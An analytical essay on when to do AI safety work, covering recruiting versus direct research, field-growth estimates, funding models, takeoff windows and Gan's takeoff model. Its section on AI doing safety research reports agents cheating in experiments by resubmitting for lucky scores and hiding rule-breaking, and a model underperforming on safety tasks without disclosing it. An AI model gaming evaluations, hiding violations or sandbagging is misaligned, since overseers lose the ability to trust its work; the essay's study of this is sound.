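Suppose the recruits recruit others. At 25% growth, with three years of training and a ten-year median, a recruit's value rises from 1.4 years to 2.3 if k is half of the field's growth rate, and to 6.0 if k equals the growth rate. In the second case the compounding cancels the crowding, except for the growth the recruits miss during training, much as future resources drop out of Cotton-Barratt's compounding model. The field's growth rate alone is therefore not enough to estimate a recruit's value.

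When a field grows quickly on its own, many of the people a recruiter signs up would have joined within a year or two anyway. For those people, she can count as extra only the time they spend in the field before they would otherwise have joined.

The shape of the timeline distribution has a large effect on a recruit's value. With no growth in the field and no retirement, a recruit is worth 8.3 years under the narrow log-normal from earlier (a ten-year median and a spread of 0.5) and 17.7 under the wide one (a spread of 1.2), because the wide one allows for very late arrivals. With 25% independent growth, the narrow distribution gives the higher value, 4.3 years compared with 1.6, because late arrivals then add little and the wide distribution puts more weight on the first three years, when the recruit is still in training. Greenblatt's timeline gives 1.0 and Ord's near-term curve gives 2.1.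 On those numbers, a recruiter who brings in one extra person a year does about as much good as a researcher if Greenblatt is right, and about twice as much if Ord is.

Growth also has to stop eventually. Ord suggested that growth that will soon plateau is better thought of as self-improvement, as when an organisation that could raise $10,000 a year becomes able to raise $1 million. Suppose a field of 1,100 people grows at 25% a year through its own recruiting until it reaches 10,000, which takes about ten years. One extra person today brings that date forward by a day and a half. After that, the field is the same size as it would have been without her, so her total contribution is 36 researcher-years whether AI arrives just after the plateau or decades later. Without the ceiling, her contribution would be about 3,600 researcher-years after thirty years.

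A plateau also weakens the argument for early direct work. In the ten years after the field stops growing, the total work done rises about 3.2-fold, compared with 9.3-fold under steady growth, so people who join late face less crowding.

### How fast the field has grown

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated how many people work on AI safety. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) found about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. Two studies from 2026 count conference papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4% of all accepted papers. *Brainrot* (2026) used a broader definition and found about 600 in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025.

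| Measure | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Technical organisations, 2022 count | 14% |
| Technical researchers, 2022 count | 28% |
| Technical staff, 2025 count | 21% |
| Technical organisations, 2025 count | 24% |
| Non-technical staff and organisations, 2025 count | about 30% |
| All staff, from the 2022 count to the 2025 count | 40% |
| Papers in *Brainrot*, 2022–2025 | 49% |
| Papers in *Whose Safety?*, 2020–2025 | 107% |

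The figure of 21% is probably too low. In 2025 McAleese gave each organisation its current headcount for every year since its founding, so his curve shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety staff in 2010. His 2022 model had each organisation grow steadily from zero, which gives a steeper curve. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this research, but McAleese's newer curve shows about 50. Growth from 50 to the 604 technical staff he counted in 2025 is 28% a year, and growth from 30 is 35%. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions always go upwards and suspected that the latest count is 50 to 100% too low. An undercount wouldn't change the growth rate if he misses the same share every year.

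Staff growth rates range from 21% to 40%, and the break-even rates in the recruiting table range from 22% to 32% for three to five years of training. A researcher therefore can't use the published counts to choose between the two kinds of work, at least if most of the growth is independent.

Much of the field's growth probably isn't due to recruiters. In 2022, McAleese expected growth to continue because of more funding, more interest as AI advances, and easier research as current systems come to resemble AGI. Recruiters may have helped with the funding, but they didn't cause the advances. Governments set up the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute, whose policy staff, together with the Office's staff, make up 75 of his 500 non-technical staff. The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of people at safety organisations, presumably because many AI researchers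 elsewhere have taken up the subject.

### Putting a price on recruits

The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, commissioned a model that compares recruiting students with paying researchers directly. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures both in quality-adjusted research years. Each is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

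In the simplest version of the model, ten undergraduates attend a programme that costs $200,000. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60. Each student therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, and the programme produces 11.6 in total, or 58 per million dollars. The full version also includes the students' ability, how far the programme moves them to more relevant topics, their productivity at each age, their chance of leaving AI, and a 20% discount for every year before the work is done.

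| Programme | Research years per $1 million, before the adjustments for time | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | 18,000 | 340 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | | 170 |
| Paying a PhD student for five years | | 35 |

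The adjustments for time (productivity, leaving the field and the discount) cut the value of the student programmes by a factor of 20 to 70. The student group loses least because some of its members are already PhD students and will start research soon. In the model, the discount changes the absolute results a lot but barely changes the ranking of student programmes, except that the student group comes first at very high discounts and ties for last at very low ones.

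The comparison with direct work is less stable. At 20% a year, a research year now is worth six research years in eight years' time. If the stipend students did their research eight years from now on average, raising the discount to 30%, which the modellers consider plausible, would cut the stipends' figure from 340 to about 117 and leave the scientist's figure near 170. Stipends would go from twice as good as direct funding to clearly worse.

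They apply the discount because the field is growing. They argue that subfields often begin by growing exponentially, and that if mechanistic interpretability had started a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. A 20% discount means dividing by 1.25 every year, which is exactly what crowding does in a field that grows by 25% a year. But their argument combines two reasons why early work is worth more, that few people are doing it and that early researchers attract others. If today's scientists attract others, the students should too, to some degree, but the model has no term for the people whom participants go on to recruit. Its k in the recruiting formula would be negative, since some participants leave without recruiting replacements, so the model may undervalue recruiting.

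Other assumptions matter even more. The scientist in the comparison has ten times average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. With average ability, the figure would be 17 instead of 170, and both the stipends and the student group would be well ahead. One reader of the published code found the ability settings at one and couldn't see where the factor of ten came from. The modellers also say that choosing between two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change a programme's final impact by a factor of a thousand.

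### People and money grow differently

A funder can also let her money grow and hire people later, if there are people to hire. *Movement building and investing to give later* gives a simple model in which there may be too few. Each year the number of people open to the cause rises in proportion to the number who already support it, and money can win over only people who are already open to it. A funder who saves everything can therefore end up with plenty of money and few people to spend it on. Even in this model, it is often best to invest a large share of the money, but some has to go to movement-building early.

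Nuño Sempere and the economist Phil Trammell modelled a movement that has money and members. Members can do direct work, recruit, or earn money for the movement, and the movement can invest its money or spend it on direct work or recruiting. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere 2020) works through two examples that differ only in how quickly the returns to direct work diminish. The parameter η measures this: 1 means logarithmic returns, and higher values mean returns diminish faster.

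A small change in η, which nobody has measured, can determine whether recruiting or direct work eventually dominates the movement's spending. When η is 1.1, spending on recruiting grows at 6.0% a year and spending on direct work at 5.1%. The share of members doing direct work halves every 84 years or so, and Sempere compares the result to a Ponzi scheme. When η is 0.9, the two kinds of spending grow almost equally, and the share takes about 3,500 years to halve. His formulas give equal growth at η = 0.896. Below that, spending on direct work grows faster and eventually takes up nearly all the movement's money.

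*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) describes both end states. In this later version, the number of members approaches a constant while spending keeps growing, whereas in the 2020 examples membership grows by 3% a year forever. The later result persuaded Trammell that his 2020 argument was wrong. He had argued that the ratio of money to people would merely fluctuate, so earning money to donate was still highly valuable. If people are the lasting shortage, more of them should do direct work or recruit.

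These results concern the very long run and apply only to a movement that is patient enough. Its yearly discount, including the risk of catastrophe, must be below r − γη, where r is the return on money and γ is the growth in labour productivity. With a 6% return, 3% productivity growth and η at 0.9, the limit is 3.3%. Sempere's discount is 0.5%. But if the work has to come before AI arrives, a constant yearly chance of arrival with a ten-year median adds 6.9 percentage points to the discount, putting it far over the limit. The median would have to be at least about 25 years away for the movement to qualify. Sempere wrote that existential risks, which he left out, might justify spending sooner, and the movement cannot reduce those risks in the 2021 version.

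In the short run, the optimal share of recruiters is small. Sempere simulated a movement with $10 billion and 100,000 members, 5% of whom leave each year. Almost everyone earns money at first, and the share of members who recruit settles at around 0.5%. He had to assume diminishing returns to recruiting, because otherwise the best plan can be to recruit so fast that the movement takes over the world almost at once. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) took it as obvious that movement-building can't always be better than direct work. He built a separate model of people's awareness of a movement and their inclination towards it to find out when movement-building is better.

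### Growth in Cook and Corlouer's models

Cook and Corlouer tested three growth rates for the funder's money: a constant 5% a year, 10% falling to 5% over five years, and their default of 20% falling to 8.5% over ten years. Slower growth lowered the best spending rate, but it stayed above the movement's actual spending rate at the time.

The direction of this result is not obvious. Suppose success rises in proportion to research, AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving with a ten-year median, and the discount and the returns to research spending stay at their defaults. It is then best to spend 10.6% of capital a year when money grows at 5%, and 4.2% when it grows at 20%, because faster growth makes saving more worthwhile. The S-shaped success curve probably explains why the earlier result differs, because a funder whose money grows slowly is poorer throughout and, as in the test of starting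 money, has to save first.

They also concluded that the movement should spend faster than it grows, but this doesn't hold in all of their main results. With medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the best spending rate for 2022–2030 is about 12%, while the default growth rate averages about 14% over the same years, so the funder's capital should still be rising.

In both of Cook and Corlouer's models, growth is proportional to what the funder already has. In the alternate model, her capacity (people, skills and trust) grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. Cook and Corlouer call using up this capacity on direct work "crunching". Under the best schedule, she crunches hardest around the time she expects AGI, but after the most likely year for it. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they asked whether it was a reason to reject the model.

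Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is better while capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI falls. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving next year and a 4.5% chance the year after. If the funder has 100 units of capacity and uses them for next year, the expected amount in place when AGI arrives is 5 units. If she waits a year, she has 120 units and the expected amount is 5.4, even though the most likely year for AGI has passed.

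The result is also less strange than it sounds, because the most likely year in a wide log-normal distribution comes well before its median. This model's timelines have medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050, but their most likely years are about 2024, 2027 and 2033. A funder with the 2040 timeline could start crunching at full strength in 2030, three years after the most likely year and ten years before the median.

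The objection is stronger against the growth rate. The yearly chance of AGI never falls by more than about 14%, 6% and 4% a year on the three timelines, respectively. Growth of 20% is always faster than that, even with the 2% discount added. Only diminishing returns, the flattening of the success curve and the end of the model's time horizon keep the funder from waiting indefinitely. Growth of 20% for thirty years would multiply her capacity by 237, which seems unlikely for a stock of people and trust. With growth of 5% and the 2040 timeline, waiting would stop being worthwhile in about 2029.

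Waiting also makes sense only if using capacity now would slow its growth. For example, a research group that takes its best mentors off teaching for an urgent project will have fewer researchers later. But people who take up AI safety because of the news will do so whether or not the group waits, and a funder who includes them in her 20% growth rate will wait too long.

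## Fast takeoff and the window for late research

Waiting helps only if there is still time to act afterwards. The models so far mostly treat the arrival of AI as a single date, but it may come in stages. The takeoff period runs from AI that can automate much of AI research to AI far beyond human experts, and in a fast takeoff this period is short. The date of superhuman AI doesn't determine how long takeoff lasts. AI might automate AI research in 2030 and pass the best human experts in 2035, or it might do both in 2035, a few weeks apart. A forecast of superhuman AI in 2035 would be right in both cases, but safety researchers would get five years of help from AI in the first and almost none in the second.

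The case for leaving research until takeoff has four premises. Later research will be better informed, because people can study systems close to the dangerous ones. AI will do much of the work, so a dollar will buy more research. There will be enough time to use the results before AI becomes too powerful to correct. And people will be able to trust the AI's work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), treats alignment research as an especially important use of AI labour and examines how automating it could fail.

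A fast takeoff threatens the third premise directly. It also weakens the fourth, since checking an AI's work takes time too.

### Hanson's argument and the replies

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), argued that little except a sudden takeoff justifies early work on AI risk. In such a takeoff, which he calls "foom", one small team's AI finds a large improvement to itself, uses it to find more, and within hours to months becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Nobody outside the team could then restrain it with law, competition or politics. Safety would depend on the AI's initial design, so the safety research would have to be done beforehand.

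Without foom, Hanson expects people to control AI systems much as they control companies and armies, which are also more powerful than any individual. Owners have good reasons to keep control of their organisations, and everyone else can deal with problems as they appear. Besides foom, the only reason he sees to hurry is a wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one, which he thinks is very hard and not obviously worth doing.

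Foom combines speed with concentration, but either can occur without the other. For example, twenty competing companies could all go through a three-month takeoff together. Hanson's safeguards require rivals, but they also require time for courts, customers and governments to react, so they could fail in a fast takeoff even if no single company got far ahead.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson explained why foom would force people to start early even if AI were probably centuries away. If a single breakthrough could bring AI at any time, an average wait of 200 years means a half-percent chance next year, which he thought was high enough to do something about. If AI needs many small advances instead, it will arrive close to the average date, and people will see it coming. His evidence for small advances included citation counts, which have a similar spread in every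 academic field, and the fairly smooth improvement of locomotives since about 1800. The "lumpiness" of progress therefore matters for the timeline distribution as well as for takeoff.

Hanson also thought it was too early to build a field. He compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to set up a discipline for preventing nuclear war, and said the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it. But he believed human-level AI was at least a century away, and most forecasters now expect it far sooner. If new researchers need three to five years of training, Hanson's rule now supports field-building. His doubts about foom could still be right. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he asked why early work on control would be especially valuable if AI progress is no lumpier than progress in other technologies.

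*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that a rapid takeoff is "a huge crux" and disagrees with him about how likely it is. Wei Dai, in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, gives four reasons for urgency that don't depend on foom:

- Property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between humans and AIs, even if no single AI dominates.
- Safe AI may cost more to design and run, so it may never catch up if unsafe systems reach the market first.
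- AIs may take over the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by ours.
- Superintelligent AIs may be able to change people's beliefs and values through propaganda or argument.

These are good reasons to think AI could go badly without foom. The second and third are also reasons to hurry, because people would have to solve the problem before unsafe AI became entrenched. The first and fourth are reasons to hurry only if the problem takes longer to solve than the warning would allow. Hanson similarly complained in the interview that a scenario by Paul Christiano explained why the consequences might be especially bad but not why anyone had to start early.

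In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Hanson said that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted." Others compared alignment to general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein. One commenter guessed that a software project's output is proportional to its duration times the logarithm of the number of programmers. Hanson's view and the commenter's rule give very different answers for a short takeoff. If 100 people would need ten years to solve a problem, solving it in 18 months would take 667 people on Hanson's view and over 20 trillion under the commenter's rule.

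AI researchers could partly overcome this limit by thinking faster. At ten times human speed, they could fit 15 years of sequential thought into 18 months, though experiments and human checks may not speed up as much. The commenter also thought the logarithmic rule might not apply if the solution is a single breakthrough that any of several independent teams could find.

Wei Dai pointed out that the advice to save resources suits a funder better than a researcher. A researcher who stays out of the field today doesn't create more researchers for later. A funder can save money, but if talent is scarce now, it will probably still be scarce once the warning signs are clear and everybody wants to spend.

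### How likely must a usable window be?

Another commenter reversed Hanson's argument. If foom and gradual progress are equally likely, and gradual progress would bring ten times as much funding, people should prepare for foom now because other funders will cover the gradual case. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work is worth ten times as much under foom, so preparing for foom is better if its probability is above 9%.

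The same reasoning applies to money saved for cheap AI researchers. Let f be the chance that takeoff leaves enough time to use them. Let m be how much trustworthy research a dollar saved now buys during takeoff, including the return on savings, relative to what it buys today. If research spending doesn't have diminishing returns, saving the money is better than spending it now when f is above 1/m.

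With logarithmic returns, suppose that people spend as much on research during takeoff as they spent before it. A usable window then makes the total amount of research 1 + m times as large. A dollar spent early adds 1/(1 + m) if there is a window and 1 if there isn't, while a saved dollar adds m/(1 + m) or nothing. Waiting is better when

f > ½ × (1 + 1/m)

| Research per dollar during takeoff, compared with now | Break-even chance of a window, constant returns | Break-even chance, logarithmic returns |
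|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 75% |
| 4 times | 25% | 63% |
| 10 times | 10% | 55% |
| 40 times | 3% | 51% |

With logarithmic returns, if others spend as much during takeoff as before, a funder needs at least an even chance of a usable window to justify waiting, however cheap AI research becomes. The lower price is available to everyone, and early spending matters most if nobody gets to buy research during takeoff. The required chance rises to about 80% if others spend four times as much as before, and falls to about 22% if they spend a quarter as much and research is 40 times cheaper.

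### Money kept for a fire alarm

Cook and Corlouer represent the window as a fire alarm, a signal that AGI is a known short time away. They leave it out of their main results but tested two versions. With a short alarm, the funder spends 10% of her money over six months, and the payoff is 36% higher than without an alarm. With a long alarm, she spends 20% over a year, and the payoff is 56% higher than without one.

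They estimated the length of the alarm by asking how far a less careful company would be behind a leader that had built AGI but held it back for safety reasons. Cook guessed half a year, with a 90% range from one month to two years. He assumed the funder could use 10% of her money, because some assets would be hard to sell quickly, payments take time, and she might not be sure the alarm was real. He also expected poor returns on this spending, because there might be panic and only a few researchers inside the leading company might have the access they need to do useful work.

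The longer alarm lets the funder spend twice as much, but she has twice as long to spend it, so her yearly spending is the same in both tests. In the model, the amount of research done after the alarm grows with yearly spending to the power of only 0.05. If she spent the full 20% within six months, she would get 3.5% more of this research than if she spent 10%. Nearly all the extra benefit of the longer alarm therefore comes from the extra time, which a fast takeoff would remove.

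Cook and Corlouer give conflicting accounts of how the possibility of an alarm affects how much to spend today. In the main text, an alarm raises the best early spending rate, a result they call perhaps unexpected. But in an appendix added about a month later, Cook used a version of the model that includes an alarm and expected that leaving it out would probably raise the spending rate.

Different assumptions about late spending may explain the contradiction. In the main text, halving the saved money reduces last-minute research by only 3%, while doubling the existing stock of research makes last-minute work 23% more productive. The funder should therefore build up research early and needn't save much. The appendix assumes that money has the same diminishing returns after the alarm as before it. With the default research exponent of 0.3, halving the saved money then reduces last-minute research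 by 19%, so the funder has a much stronger reason to save. If this is right, an alarm could raise or lower the best spending rate, depending on an exponent that nobody has measured.

The exponent also causes the units problem that Philip Trammell found. The table shows how much research $400 million a year adds before and after the alarm, leaving out the effect of existing research.

| Unit of money in the model | Before the alarm (power 0.3) | After the alarm (power 0.05) | After, compared with before |
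|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 381 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| Millions of dollars | 6.0 | 1.3 | 22% |
| Billions of dollars | 0.76 | 0.96 | 126% |

Last-minute spending comes out nearly worthless when the budget is measured in dollars, but better than ordinary spending when it is measured in billions of dollars. A funder's best plan can't depend on the choice of unit. Trammell thought that the general approach was largely on the right track for a funder who controls the whole budget, but that the mistakes made its numerical conclusions unreliable.

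Cook replied that when spending is measured in millions of dollars, a lower exponent does at least mean lower returns, as he intended. In a future version, he planned to use the same exponent before and after the alarm, with a separate multiplier for late spending. If the multiplier were one half, late spending would buy half as much, whatever the unit. The error doesn't affect the main grid of spending rates, which leaves out the alarm, but the 36% and 56% gains come from the part of the model that contains the error.

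### Gan's model of the takeoff period

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the takeoff period month by month. A company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. The one-year limit represents the time a foreign rival would need to catch up.

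Capability, F, goes from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. K is total computing power, and x and s are the shares of it that go to capability research and safety research. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and λ is the hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe.

F′ = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

S′ = a × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05))

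λ = (h(F) + k(F) × F′) × e^(−S)

State hazard, h, is the danger per month of operating an AI system of a given capability, and step hazard, k, is the danger of each advance to a stronger system. Slowing down adds months of state hazard but leaves the total step hazard unchanged, so delay makes people safer only if they learn enough in the extra time. How much they learn depends on the productivity of safety research, a, which nobody has measured.

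The scenario takes its numbers from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which thinks takeoff would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe, or about 40% with a strict safety regime. Gan treats this regime as a twelve-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to reduce the risk that much. A month of research at the usual 5% share of computing power would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which sets a = 1.

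Without new safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final AI system would be 2.82 a month, or a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, so safety research has to cut it 57-fold, which takes 5.8 halvings. Giving safety research all the computing power raises its share of that power 20-fold, but because of diminishing returns people learn only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, and all 5.8 halvings take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, 18 for takeoff at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

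| Productivity of safety research (a) | Months per halving | Minimum months needed | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 8.6 | yes |
| 1 | 2.9 | 17.2 | yes |
| 0.69 | 4.3 | 24.9 | only just |
| 0.57 | 5.2 | 30 | unknown |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 34 | no |
| 0.25 | 11.7 | 69 | no |

The minimum is generous because it leaves no computing power for developing AI. The plan that works at 0.69 puts all computing power into safety for a year and then repeats the normal development path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below 1, customers can lose as little as 4.1%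 under a plan of this type.

Takeoff speed changes the result about as much as productivity does. With the final system's hazard held fixed, shortening the full-speed takeoff from 18 months to 6 raises the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.96. If takeoff lasts a month, the minimum rises to 1.3, even with the extra year. These figures come from simply substituting the shorter takeoffs into Gan's formula, and they may understate the effect, since a rival might also catch up sooner in a faster takeoff.

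The assumed level of risk matters less than it seems to, because Gan sets the ceiling so that a company at fitted productivity uses exactly the permitted year. Lowering the full-speed risk to 25% therefore lowers the ceiling too and leaves the required productivity unchanged. If the ceiling instead stays at 0.0492, the final hazard has to fall only 12-fold, which takes 10.5 months and a productivity of 0.35.

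Research done before takeoff can also reduce what is left to do. If earlier work halves the final system's hazard one more time than Gan assumes, the company needs 2.9 fewer months of research using all its computing power, and the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to about 0.48. If productivity is half the fitted value, the same early result saves 5.9 months. Early research is therefore most valuable if late research is unproductive, provided the early results still apply to much stronger systems.

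### When later learning is better

Gan also compares different starting dates for a twelve-month pause in which the company moves its computing from capability research to safety. Without a pause, the risk is 75%. Late research has two possible advantages: stronger AI may make it more productive, and its results have less time to go out of date.

| Productivity growth during takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, starting at the best time |
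|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| threefold | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| none | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| threefold | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both advantages apply, and even then it lowers the final risk from 30% to just 27%. Losing half of all knowledge in 18 months means losing 37% a year, about five times the rate implied by Ord's guess for early research. Even this rapid loss gives almost no reason to wait unless productivity also grows. Fading makes knowledge worth less no matter when the company gets it, and early knowledge also protects people during the months before a later pause would have begun.

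Delaying a pause does more harm the earlier the danger comes. In this scenario, three quarters of the danger comes after month 15, so a company loses little by waiting until month 9 to start its pause. After month 15.9, a pause with the usual amount of safety research increases the danger, because the current system is already risky and little future danger is left to reduce.

A limit on monthly risk can also favour a later pause. With both advantages and a ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep both promises. The knowledge from an earlier pause would fade too much to protect people from the final systems, and by month 15.8 the company is about to exceed the ceiling. With the original ceiling of 0.0492, no starting date works, because even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, almost three times as long as the deadline allows.

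Gan's main scenario assumes that stronger AI speeds up capability research tenfold and doesn't make safety research more productive. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on LessWrong gave a reason to expect some gap like this. Capability research may be easier to automate because people can judge it by objective results such as revenue, while they have to judge alignment research by their own fallible opinion. If so, AI that is good at research would shorten the time left for safety research before it did much to help with that research.

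### How well AI does safety research now

AI can already do some safety research very well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery and hallucination. For each failure, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried them on a small language model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip and was scored with tests for that failure. The agents could work for up to 48 hours.

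The agents reduced all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

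The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their methods, while the humans submitted one idea each. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raises it somewhat. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, and a human researcher cost $150. If their hours were equally useful, a dollar spent on agents would buy about 37 times as much research. For this kind of work, the premise that AI will do much of the research already looks sound.

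Trust is harder to establish. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid that they had broken a rule. The researchers could exclude the cheating they detected, and they had objective tests of whether a method worked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that when research has no such tests, even AI agents that aren't attempting sabotage could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments. People could release a misaligned system as a result.

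Judging which research is worth doing is one of these harder tasks. Baig, Joren and Benton tested models on this in *TASTE* (2026), using 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. Agents can make up for poor judgement by trying 150 methods when each trial takes half an hour, but not when one project takes months or nobody can tell whether it succeeded.

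The amount of work that AI can do unaided is growing quickly. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that public models can complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued for 18 months, the length would reach 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. METR also found progress on tasks that are hard to score. But the same abilities speed up capability research, so the trend supports the premise that AI will do the work but weakens the premise about time.

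AI systems may also not put the same effort into safety research as into other work. OpenAI reported in November that one of its models did worse on some safety research tasks than on comparable capability tasks, and that the model did not disclose this to users.

These results also affect which work people should do early. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment could search quickly because humans had already built and checked the tests. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't work more generally. A researcher who expects a slow takeoff can reasonably leave much of the search for training methods to later AI. But people have to build good tests before the window opens, and for problems such as supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, they still have to work out what a good test would be.

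## Future spending by governments, AI companies and other donors

Whether a researcher should build those tests now also depends on how much work other people will do. If returns are logarithmic, crowding halves the value of a year of her work when others do 2,000 researcher-years by the deadline instead of 1,000.

Crowding doesn't always change the best time to work. If others double their work in every possible future, a year of research now and a year of research in 2036 both lose half their value, and the choice between them stays the same. Her timing should change only if the extra work comes late. Let p be the chance that AI arrives at an early date, A the total that others spend by then, L the total that they spend by a late date, and g the factor by which saved money grows in between. A dollar spent now is worth p/A + (1 − p)/L, and a saved dollar is worth g(1 − p)/L. Spending now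 is better if

L/A > (g − 1) × (1 − p)/p

If the chance of early arrival is 20% and savings double, acting now is better than saving only if others spend more than four times as much by the late date as by the early one. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed ratios from 1.4 to 30, which fall on both sides of that threshold. Large spending later favours acting now because saved money can help only in the late case, where the other spending makes each extra dollar less useful.

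### Work that gains from a large later programme

The crowding effect applies when people's work is interchangeable, but early work that teaches later researchers something becomes more valuable when there are more of them. If a researcher's year makes everybody's later work 0.1% more useful, it is worth one ordinary year when others do 1,000 researcher-years. When they do 10,000, it is worth ten ordinary years, because an ordinary year loses nine tenths of its value while hers keeps its full value. With square-root returns, doubling the later work makes her year 41% more valuable and an ordinary year 29% less valuable.

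A large programme might also find the same idea without the researcher, in which case she only makes it available sooner. Or its managers might never read her work. So the argument is strongest for ideas that the programme will need at the start and that its own staff are unlikely to think of.

Donors can also complement one another. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding from any single source. A dollar from another donor can therefore allow Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's largest funding partner, to give about a dollar more. A group working on European policy also benefits from having identifiably European donors. Open Philanthropy says it can typically offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, though it was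 trying to recruit donors when it wrote this.

It can be better to wait if later spending by others will make a donor's money more useful. If a government starts a large programme in 2035 and won't pay for independent critics of its work, a donor who still has money can fund them. But someone whose ideas would shape the programme has to act before it begins.

### Outside research in Cook and Corlouer's model

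Cook and Corlouer expect their model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out research by outsiders, especially for people with long timelines. They add that a funder can ignore this research if outsiders do little of it, but that if they do a lot, "our own spending schedule does not matter."

Users can approximate outside research by raising the discount or by letting the stock of research grow by itself, but neither method works well. If the stock grows 10% a year, it doubles every seven years without any spending, and outsiders in the model do more research only because the funder has done more. Cook and Corlouer suggest adding a separate term for outside research.

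The stripped-down model has only money and research, so this can be tested by hand. The funder has $4 billion growing at 10% a year, and the research exponent is 0.3. For the table, research doesn't lose value over time, success follows the curve for hard safety, and AGI is equally likely to arrive in year 5 or year 15. The funder's own money buys roughly 5 to 7 units of research a year.

| Outside research, units a year | Chance of success, spending 4% a year | Spending 12% | Spending 25% | Gain from the best of these over 4% |
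|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 8 points |
| 5 | 65.7% | 70.3% | 72.8% | 7 points |
| 10 | 81.4% | 85.5% | 87.5% | 6 points |
| 20 | 97.7% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 1 point |
| 20, but only after year 5 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 59.9% | 4 points |

The remark is right when outsiders do three or four times as much research as the funder from the beginning. Her spending still matters then, because the chance of success without it would be 93.0%. But when outsiders do about as much research as she does, the schedule matters nearly as much as before, and the best of the three rates changes from 12% to 25%. Outsiders will probably have solved the problem by year 15, so she should concentrate on year 5. The same is true if outside research is plentiful but starts late, as in the last row. A funder who expects a lot of outside research therefore also has to consider when it will happen.

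Adding outside spending as a separate term captures only part of crowding, because it assumes that outsiders never use up the projects the funder would have paid for. In the model, the funder's $480 million a year buys 6.4 units of research. If outsiders spend $1.5 billion a year on the same list of projects, and both sums go into the formula together, the funder's $480 million adds only 0.8 units.

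Cook and Corlouer also mention a more radical alternative, in which a funder only speeds up research that would happen anyway. Getting a result two years earlier then helps only if AGI arrives during those two years. If AGI has a 7% chance of arriving each year, the probability of this is about 13%.

### When other funders respond

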